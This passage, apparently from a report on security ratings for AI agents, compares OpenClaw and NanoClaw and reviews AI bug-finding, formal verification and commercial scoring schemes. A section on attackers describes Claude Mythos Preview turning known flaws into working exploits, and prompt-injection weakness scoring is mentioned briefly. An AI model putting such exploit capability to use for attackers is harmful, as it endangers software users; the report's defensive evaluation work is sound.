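The newest models have found vulnerabilities even in large programs. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organizations in April 2026, on 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The Decoder reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found in Firefox 150, a far larger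 program than OpenClaw.

Using a model this way may not take much expertise. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways to search for logic bugs, which are hard to detect automatically because they rarely make a program crash. The simplest methods worked best, so a small project could get much of the benefit without building a system as elaborate as GitHub's.

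### Proving that code is safe

A mathematical proof could also make complexity matter less, because a person wouldn't have to read the code. In formal verification, someone writes down a property that a program must have, then proves that it holds for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit this work because their mistakes do no harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

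Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. No team could review that much text, but a reliable proof checker makes reviewing it unnecessary.

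EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs apply to 239 test programs, to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and to a model of one kind of processor and of Linux. This is a narrower scope than the phrase "123 libraries" might suggest. Within those limits, the proofs guarantee that each program will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

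OpenClaw's worst problems were flaws such as an adapter accepting a stranger because of a matching display name, which doesn't cause a crash. To rule out that flaw, someone would first have to state the correct rule, such as "only the permanent ID of a permitted person can start a request". Claude's proofs started from tests that the libraries' developers had already written. If a prover had started from OpenClaw's old Telegram test, which required the adapter to accept a permitted username, it could have proved the flawed behaviour correct.

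Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only the stated property and the chosen model of the program. They work for a company that sells verification, but they welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs. They describe how the head of Claude Code had a model translate the Claude Agent SDK into a formal language, which led to 16 sets of proposed fixes. NanoClaw depends on that SDK, so its users benefit from the fixes, but the exercise did not prove the SDK correct.

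Proofs are more valuable where a written standard exists. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in Linux follows its published specification. No comparable standard sets out what an agent may do with a user's files and messages, so OpenClaw's developers would have to write one. A program with one shared permission check would need a much shorter specification than one with 15 separate checks.

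### What AI auditors miss and misjudge

The published results for AI auditors are much better evidence of precision than of recall. GitHub and Anthropic counted the flaws their systems found, but nobody knows how many the systems missed in the same code. Sigma Prime, a company that audits software, estimates that language models still miss about 20% of critical flaws, and says that finding the rest by hand takes up about 60% of its audit time. The 20% estimate could be too high, because the company has a commercial reason to emphasize what people add, or too low, because it can't count flaws that both the models and its staff missed.

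Language models also have difficulty judging intent, although they do it better than fixed rules. GitHub's system had the most trouble deciding what to trust in desktop applications, because it was often unclear whether other programs on the user's computer were trustworthy. Agents may pose the same problem, since they often run on a user's computer and start other programs there. When a program had several layers of access checks, the system sometimes overlooked one and reported a flaw that another layer already prevented. A more complex design can therefore cause more false alarms, even with an AI auditor.

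Mythos Preview often misjudged how serious a flaw was. Of the 27 flaws in its published advisories that had CVE numbers, the model overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. It rated eight as critical, but only one kept that rating. It described a flaw in the workflow program Temporal as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The severity of a flaw in an agent also depends on permissions and how the agent is installed, and these details are often not in the source code.

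The 90.8% confirmation rate may not hold for all the findings. Help Net Security notes that the 1,900 sent to reviewers were probably not a random sample, so the other 21,119 may be much less accurate. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* makes a similar objection to earlier figures from Anthropic, arguing that outsiders can't tell whether the published successes are typical without knowing the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. It adds that in tests of similar models, the ones that found nearly every real bug also reported convincing but imaginary flaws in code that was already fixed.

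Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tested Mythos Preview, observed that a language model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. Cloudflare saw a clear improvement with Mythos Preview, and The Decoder reports that the company had fewer false alarms from it than from human testers. But the number of findings can still overwhelm the people who check them. At 15 minutes each, the 21,119 unreviewed findings would take about 5,280 hours, more than two and a half years of work for one person. Anthropic had not yet reported some of the vulnerabilities it had confirmed, because it and its partners didn't have enough reviewers.

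Results also change between runs. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, from the security company Tenable, reports that the number and severity of findings varied by as much as 30% between repeated tests. GitHub recommends several runs, preferably with different models. If each run had an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw, three runs would find it 87.5% of the time. Runs of the same model are not fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller. In a trial audit, a rater should report what each run found as well as the combined total.

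### Attackers can use the same tools

A model that finds flaws for developers can also find them for attackers. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for ways to take control of a program remotely, and had a working attack the next morning.

Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning known flaws into attacks. In Anthropic's test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, it succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The test was easier than a real attack because each attempt started from a known crash and the researchers had removed the browser's sandbox.

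False alarms waste less of an attacker's time than a defender's. An attacker can have a model try each possible flaw on a private copy of an open-source agent, discard the failures, and stop at the first success. Developers have to check every plausible report, fix the real flaws without breaking anything else, and get users to install the fixes. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports from the Mythos project, but only 97 fixes had reached the affected programs.

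Whether complexity still matters therefore depends on how many flaws remain after everyone has used the new tools. Suppose a small program starts with two serious flaws and another, 15 times larger, starts with 30. If an auditor finds each flaw with the same probability, and developers fix everything it finds, the chance that at least one flaw remains is:

| Share of flaws that the auditor finds | Small program, 2 flaws | Large program, 30 flaws |
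|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 19% | 96% |
| 99% | 2% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 3% |

An auditor that finds 90% of flaws makes the small program fairly safe but hardly helps the large one, because an attacker needs only one flaw. At 99.9%, both programs probably have no flaws left, and the difference in size matters little. The calculation assumes that the auditor does equally well on both programs and that missing one flaw doesn't make missing another more likely. The first assumption probably makes the large program look safer than it is, since an auditor may find a smaller share of the flaws in a larger codebase. The second can make the large program look less safe than it is. If its 30 flaws were copies of one mistake, an auditor might find or miss them all together. At a 90% detection rate, the chance that any remained would then be 10% instead of 96%, although a miss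 would leave all 30 in place.

No published test shows that an AI auditor finds 99% of the flaws in an agent's code. Researchers could use OpenClaw's advisories to measure the share a current model finds. For each flaw published after the model's training data ends, they would give the model the full repository as it was before the fix and check whether it finds the flaw. Repeating the test with flaws planted in NanoClaw would show whether the model still finds a smaller share in OpenClaw, the larger program.

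## Combining the measures into a rating

A rater who has taken these measurements still has to decide how much each should count. Studies of past vulnerabilities support giving some weight to size, but they don't show how to weigh it against logic, dependencies and architecture. Existing security ratings help only a little, because most don't score complexity.

### Where complexity enters existing schemes

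The security firm Trail of Bits treats complexity as its own category. Its *Evaluating blockchain security maturity* (2023) lists nine categories for judging blockchain programs, including access controls, documentation, testing and "complexity management". Reviewers rate each as weak, moderate, satisfactory or strong. The firm uses different categories for other kinds of software.

The firm's detailed criteria, *Blockchain Maturity Evaluation*, describe weak complexity management as unnecessary complexity that hinders review, such as heavy nesting, duplicated code or functions that do too much. A satisfactory program has little unnecessary complexity, with the remaining complexity explained, and is easy to test. The criteria include no rule for combining the nine categories, so a client gets a rating for each category but no overall rating.

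One of these criteria shows how easily a rating scale can be worded wrongly. The list for a moderate rating includes functions with a cyclomatic complexity of 11 or more, and a program must meet every moderate criterion to be rated satisfactory. Taken literally, this means a program with only simple functions could never be rated satisfactory. The firm presumably meant that high complexity should keep a program at moderate.

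Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating product security, sets seven assurance levels. Levels 1 to 4 have no separate requirement for a program's internal structure. Level 5 requires "well-structured internals", and levels 6 and 7 require "minimally complex internals". These requirements apply to the part of the product that enforces its security rules, roughly what a rater of agents would call the trusted code.

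The standard sets no numerical limit on complexity. According to the Common Criteria manual for evaluators, the developer defines "well-structured" and "complex", and the evaluator decides whether the definitions are reasonable. Two products at level 6 may therefore have met quite different tests. The manual suggests counting decision points and logical paths, and warns that unused or redundant code also makes a program harder to understand. According to the standard, level 4 is the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product, so the complexity requirements at higher levels mainly suit products designed to meet them.

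Scorecard, a free tool from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, checks development practices that a complexity rating leaves out, such as code review, pinned dependencies and signed releases. None of its checks measures the size or complexity of the code. Each check gets 0 to 10 points, or a question mark if the tool can't reach a conclusion. In OpenSSF's example, a project has a total of 7.9 out of 10 although six of its 16 checks scored zero. OpenSSF warns that you can't tell from a total which practices a project follows.

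The MCP-in-SoS framework scores weaknesses in the servers that give agents their tools. For each type of weakness, Kumar and colleagues multiply ratings for the likelihood and severity of an attack by the number of ways developers can introduce the weakness and the number of consequences it can have. They then combine the results for the whole server:

server risk = typical severity × log₁₀(number of findings + 1)

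The typical severity is a kind of average that gives extra weight to the worst findings. The formula multiplies this average by 1 for 9 findings, by 2 for 99, and by 3 for 999. It has no term for complexity, although the size of the codebase affects the result indirectly through the number of findings.

Kumar and colleagues also rescale the results so that the lowest-risk server in the sample scores 0 and the highest-risk one scores 100. Adding a server to the sample can therefore change another server's risk band. The general databases behind the formula fit agents poorly in places. For example, the type of weakness that the researchers link to prompt injection scores only 5 out of 100.

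The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) comes from Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents, although the company also lists contributors and reviewers from several outside organizations. AIRQ rates how exposed an agent is, how much damage a compromised agent could do, and how well its default controls protect the user. It does not include code complexity as a factor. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw Agent Security Risks* gives OpenClaw 8.58 out of 10 for exposure, 9.25 out of 10 for possible damage, and 1 out of 15 for controls.

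AIRQ also raises an agent's exposure score when evidence shows a specific flaw. For this reason, four of OpenClaw's ten input surfaces score 5 on a scale that nominally ends at 4. The increase makes sense for a user who wants to know about proven attacks, but it penalizes a famous agent compared with one nobody has examined.

### How OpenClaw got an A, a B, a C and a zero

At least three commercial services graded OpenClaw in March and April 2026. The results appear in SpiderRating's *OpenClaw 2026.3.1 Security Evaluation*, Octokraft's *When Good Analysis Misses Critical Problems* (2026), and AgentAvow's post *We Scanned 231 OpenClaw Skills for Security Vulnerabilities*. All three services promote their own scanning tools alongside the results.

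| Rating | OpenClaw's grade |
|---|---|
| SpiderRating, automated scan | F |
| SpiderRating, after manual review | B (7.3 out of 10) |
| Octokraft, first run on 13 March | A (93.6 out of 100) |
| Octokraft, after new scoring rules | C (60.0 out of 100) |
| AgentAvow, April | 0 out of 100 |

SpiderRating gave OpenClaw an F based on 18 findings, all false alarms. They were mainly caused by a rule that flagged an ordinary JavaScript text search as a Python command that runs code. After the correction, OpenClaw scored 10 out of 10 for security, 9.2 for project health and 3.0 for its tool descriptions, for an overall B.

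The perfect security score shows only that SpiderRating's 46 rules had no real matches. The February snapshot by Suwansathit and colleagues already contained 190 OpenClaw advisories, many for mistakes in permission checks that simple rules often miss. SpiderRating's scanner also selected only 325 of 3,566 source files, leaving out important directories such as the browser code. The company says a manual review of the excluded code found no real problems.

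Octokraft changed its rules because an A seemed wrong for OpenClaw, a project with eight recent CVEs. New security scans lowered the grade to 87.3, and a language model that looked for failures in the program's behaviour lowered it to 70.0. Octokraft then stopped rewarding the volume of tests. OpenClaw had 480,000 lines of tests, but they covered 29% of the code by Octokraft's measure. Its test score fell from 100 to 36, yet the overall grade fell by only 0.4 points.

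The last revision brought the grade down to 60.0. One new rule caps a program's grade at C if its security score is below 30. OpenClaw scored 29.7 on the full scorecard in Octokraft's *OpenClaw Scores a C. The Most-Starred Project on GitHub Has Real Problems* (2026), so one fewer finding might have lifted the cap.

Several of Octokraft's changes were sensible, but the company kept revising its rules until the grade matched what it already knew about OpenClaw. OpenClaw's C is therefore weak evidence that the new rules work. Octokraft would have to test them on programs whose security records had not influenced the rules, much as Zhang and colleagues tested ClawAudit on later advisories.

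AgentAvow based its zero on 19 findings, which the company doesn't report checking by hand. It also gave zero to ClawHub's repository, which had 305. A scale that reaches its lowest point after so few findings can't distinguish between the two. This may also partly explain AgentAvow's claim that most projects are either clean or deeply flawed.

Different weights can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the underlying scores. Alvarez (2026), in *Most Popular and Innovative AI Agents Compared (2026)*, gave NanoClaw 6.3 out of 10 and OpenClaw 6.0:

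| Factor | Weight | OpenClaw | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 30% | 2 | 7 |
| Code quality | 20% | 4 | 6 |
| Orchestration (control of agents and tasks) | 20% | 9 | 7 |
| Ecosystem | 15% | 10 | 5 |
| Popularity | 10% | 10 | 6 |
| Hardware efficiency | 5% | 5 | 5 |

With equal weights, OpenClaw would outscore NanoClaw 6.7 to 6.0. If only security and code quality counted, in the same proportion as before, NanoClaw would outscore OpenClaw 6.6 to 2.8. OpenClaw's popularity and large collection of add-ons almost make up for its poor security score, although neither makes it safer to run.

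The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, rates AI models, agents and tool servers by attacking them, as its *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) explains. After nine months of experience, it concluded that a single evaluation engine gives only one viewpoint and that the field needs evaluators to check one another's results. A buyer who sees two conflicting grades should first compare what each one measured, then look at the underlying findings.

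### Scoring four factors

The following rating is an illustration rather than a tested standard. It scores size, logic, dependencies and architecture from 0 to 4, and a higher score means more complexity. The criteria for the first three are:

| Score | Size: the project's own runtime lines | Logic: highest cyclomatic complexity of any function on a route to a privileged action | Dependencies: distinct runtime packages, including transitive ones |
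|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 2,000 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
| 1 | 2,001 to 10,000 | 6 to 10 | 11 to 50 |
| 2 | 10,001 to 50,000 | 11 to 20 | 51 to 250 |
| 3 | 50,001 to 250,000 | 21 to 50 | 251 to 1,250 |
| 4 | More than 250,000 | More than 50 | More than 1,250 |

The size scale is logarithmic, with each limit five times the one before. At 200 lines an hour, the limits correspond to 10, 50, 250 and 1,250 hours of careful reading. On a linear scale that gave OpenClaw's 434,453 lines a 4, NanoClaw would have scored 0.04 in March, with about 3,900 lines, and would score 0.27 now, with 29,300. The score would hardly reflect that growth, although it lengthened a careful review from half a week to almost four weeks.

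Architecture gets up to two points for isolation and up to two for how the program enforces its rules:

- **Isolation:** 0 if the whole agent program runs in a container or virtual machine, 1 if only its tools do, and 2 if neither does.
- **Enforcement:** 0 if each security rule has one shared check, 1 if some rule has two to four separate checks, and 2 if some rule has five or more.

Each score also gets a confidence level. High confidence means an independent count supports the score or all published counts give the same score. Medium means the score relies on the developer's own figures or on evidence that may be out of date. Low means the score comes from an estimate. In AIRQ, Adversa AI similarly rates the strength of the public evidence for each claim.

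| Factor | OpenClaw | Confidence | NanoClaw | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4 | High | 2 | Medium |
| Logic | Unknown | None | Unknown | None |
| Dependencies | 3 | Low | 2 | Low |
| Architecture | 4 | Medium | 1 | Medium |

The uncertainty in OpenClaw's exact line count doesn't affect its size score, because every published total is well above 250,000 lines. Octokraft's total is still roughly 620,000 after subtracting test lines. NanoClaw's score depends on information from its own website.

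No one has published the cyclomatic complexity of the functions on either agent's privileged routes. Octokraft counted 1,788 "code smells" (patterns that often suggest poor design) in OpenClaw, but that count covers the whole program and many kinds of problem. Logic therefore stays unknown for both agents until someone measures those functions.

The dependency scores use the earlier rough estimates of 630 to 770 packages for OpenClaw and 110 to 130 for NanoClaw. NanoClaw's estimate would have to nearly double before its score changed.

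For architecture, OpenClaw's default installation gets two points because it runs the agent and its tools outside any container. It gets two more because 15 chat adapters each had their own code for checking senders. NanoClaw runs the whole agent in a container but gets one point because two parts of its host code had separate checks for files. The confidence is only medium because both projects have changed since researchers described these checks.

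### Changing the weights

An unknown score can be anything from 0 to 4, so the overall rating has to be a range. With L for the unknown logic score and equal weights, the calculations are:

OpenClaw: (4 + L + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.75 to 3.75

NanoClaw: (2 + L + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.25 to 2.25

If the rater entered zero for the unknown factor, each agent would get the lowest rating in its range, and developers would have a reason not to measure their code. Averaging only the known factors is less obviously wrong, but it assumes the logic is about as complex as everything else.

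| Rule | OpenClaw | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.75 to 3.75 | 1.25 to 2.25 |
| Architecture counts double | 3.0 to 3.8 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| The worst factor decides | 4 | 2 to 4 |

OpenClaw rates as more complex under either average, even if its logic is as simple as possible and NanoClaw's is as complex as possible. The dependency estimates could also be wrong without reversing the order. If OpenClaw's dependency score were 2 and NanoClaw's were 3, their equal-weight ranges would meet at 2.5 but not overlap.

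Where the rater draws the system boundary matters more. If the rater counts Claude Code as part of NanoClaw, NanoClaw's size score rises from 2 to 4 and its equal-weight range becomes 1.75 to 2.75. The top of that range equals the bottom of OpenClaw's. Counting Claude Code's own dependencies could raise NanoClaw's range further.

The worst factor is more useful as a prompt to investigate than as the overall rating. An attacker needs only one flaw, but a high size score is only a warning that flaws may exist. If the worst factor set the rating, OpenClaw would stay at 4 even if its users turned on the sandbox and its developers replaced all 15 sender checks with one. Provided that no other rule had separate checks, those two changes would lower its architecture score from 4 to 1 and its equal-weight range to between 2.0 and 3.0.

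The rater should publish the four scores and their confidence levels before any average. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification system for agents, gives no total. It describes each agent by its position on six axes, including architecture and security, and allows a range where common installations differ. The eight agent platforms it classifies all have different profiles, and an average would hide many of those differences. Averaging the four scores has the same problem, because a large program with strong isolation and a small one with none can have the same average but need different remedies.

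### Errors and ways to game the score

Line count, file count and total cyclomatic complexity all mostly measure size, so averaging them as separate factors counts size three times. A large program with simple, well-isolated code might score 4 on each of these and 0 for architecture. Its average would be 3.0, but it would be 2.0 if the rater used line count alone for size. A rater should combine closely related measures into one factor before applying weights.

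The four-factor rating reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A larger program usually needs more packages. It also has more functions, so at least one is more likely to be very complex. Part of the gap between OpenClaw and NanoClaw therefore comes from counting their difference in size more than once. A rater could instead report the share of functions on privileged routes that have a cyclomatic complexity above 10, which depends less on the number of functions.

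Dividing findings by lines of code can make a program look safer just because it has grown. A program with 60 findings in 60,000 lines has one finding per thousand lines. If its developers add 60,000 lines of harmless tables, the rate falls to 0.5, although all 60 findings remain and reviewers have more to read. Octokraft's last revision included a "LOC dilution fix" for its density calculation (LOC means lines of code). Dividing by lines can also worsen a program's score when developers remove code, as BoringSSL's figures showed. The rater should report the number of findings and the number of lines separately.

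**Splitting functions.** A function with 20 decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 21 and a logic score of 3. If a developer splits it into four functions with five decisions each, every function has a complexity of 6 and the logic score falls to 1, but the program still makes 20 decisions on the same route. The split may help reviewers if each function has a clear job. The rater should confirm this by reading the code, and should record the total number of decisions on the route before and after the split.

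Developers can improve a project's rating by moving its code into dependencies. If NanoClaw's developers moved 20,000 of its 29,300 lines into a new package, its size score would fall from 2 to 1. One extra package would probably leave the dependency score at 2, so the overall rating would improve by 0.25 even though the same code would still run on the user's machine. A rater can prevent this by counting a package as the project's own code if the same team maintains it or if hardly anyone else uses it. The same rule should apply to plugins that the user installs.

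Publishing the criteria makes the rating easier to game, but keeping them secret would stop anyone from checking it. Publishing the raw measurements next to the scores is a better protection than secrecy. Readers can then see when a program's size score improved only because it shrank from 250,100 lines to 249,900.

### Using the rating beside possible damage

A complexity rating needs a separate description of what the agent can reach and do. A complex agent that can only read a public calendar may need less attention than a simple one that can publish a company's software. The description should list the files, credentials, network access and other powers the agent has, and which actions need approval. AIRQ's damage score could be a starting point, but it applies to the default configuration, so the rater has to adjust it for the installation under review.

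| | Agent can do little damage | Agent can do serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | Install updates and repeat the counts | Read all of the project's own trusted code |
| High complexity | Review the boundary and keep privileges low | Add isolation and remove features before relying on review |

At 200 lines an hour, a company with 200 hours for code review can read about 40,000 lines. That covers all of NanoClaw's own code but only about 9% of OpenClaw's. For OpenClaw, reviewers should start with the Gateway, the command policy and the chat adapters that the company uses. If a trial audit shows that an AI tool reliably finds flaws in one of those parts, they can spend more time on the others.

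A high architecture score is a reason to add or strengthen an isolation boundary before starting a long review. An OpenClaw user, for example, can turn on the sandbox today, which takes far less time than reading the whole program. After the boundary changes, the rater should update both the complexity scores and the description of possible damage.

**Removing features.** If the size and dependency scores are high, the user should ask which chat services, plugins and tools the agent needs. Removing a plugin lowers the scores only if its code and packages no longer load. Removing shell access may barely change the line count, but it greatly limits the possible damage.

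Small differences between ratings shouldn't decide which agent to buy. No single score should control permissions automatically either, because a false alarm could disable a useful tool and a missed flaw could let a dangerous one run unrestricted. AgentAvow's "trust gateway" automatically blocks tools that score 10 or less, unless the user overrides it, and doesn't limit how often tools that score above 95 can run. At the scores published in spring 2026, such a gateway would have blocked OpenClaw's code, while SpiderRating gave the project full marks for security.

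### When to rate again

A rating applies to one version and one configuration. SpiderRating graded OpenClaw 2026.3.1, released on 2 March, but version 2026.3.8 was already out when it published the result. Some releases contain thousands of changes, so nobody can repeat the whole rating by hand for each one.

The rater can instead automate the line, function and package counts for every release. Some events also call for a person to look at the architecture again:

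- a change to the code that checks permissions, identifies senders or handles files at a boundary;
- a new plugin, chat service, tool or isolation layer;
- a change to a setting that controls approvals, isolation or credentials;
- an advisory that reveals a kind of flaw the rating did not consider;
- a score that moves into a new band.

NanoClaw could soon meet the last condition. It needs to grow by about 70% to pass 50,000 lines, which would take roughly two months at its average pace since March.

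Changes to the scoring rules also require a new rating. OpenSSF notes that Scorecard's results change as it adds and refines checks, and Octokraft's grade for OpenClaw fell from A to C without a comparable change in the code. When the rules or tools change, the rater should score the previous version again with the new ones. If that version scored 2.5 under the old rules and 3.0 under the new ones, and the latest version scores 3.1, only 0.1 of the 0.6 increase comes from the code.
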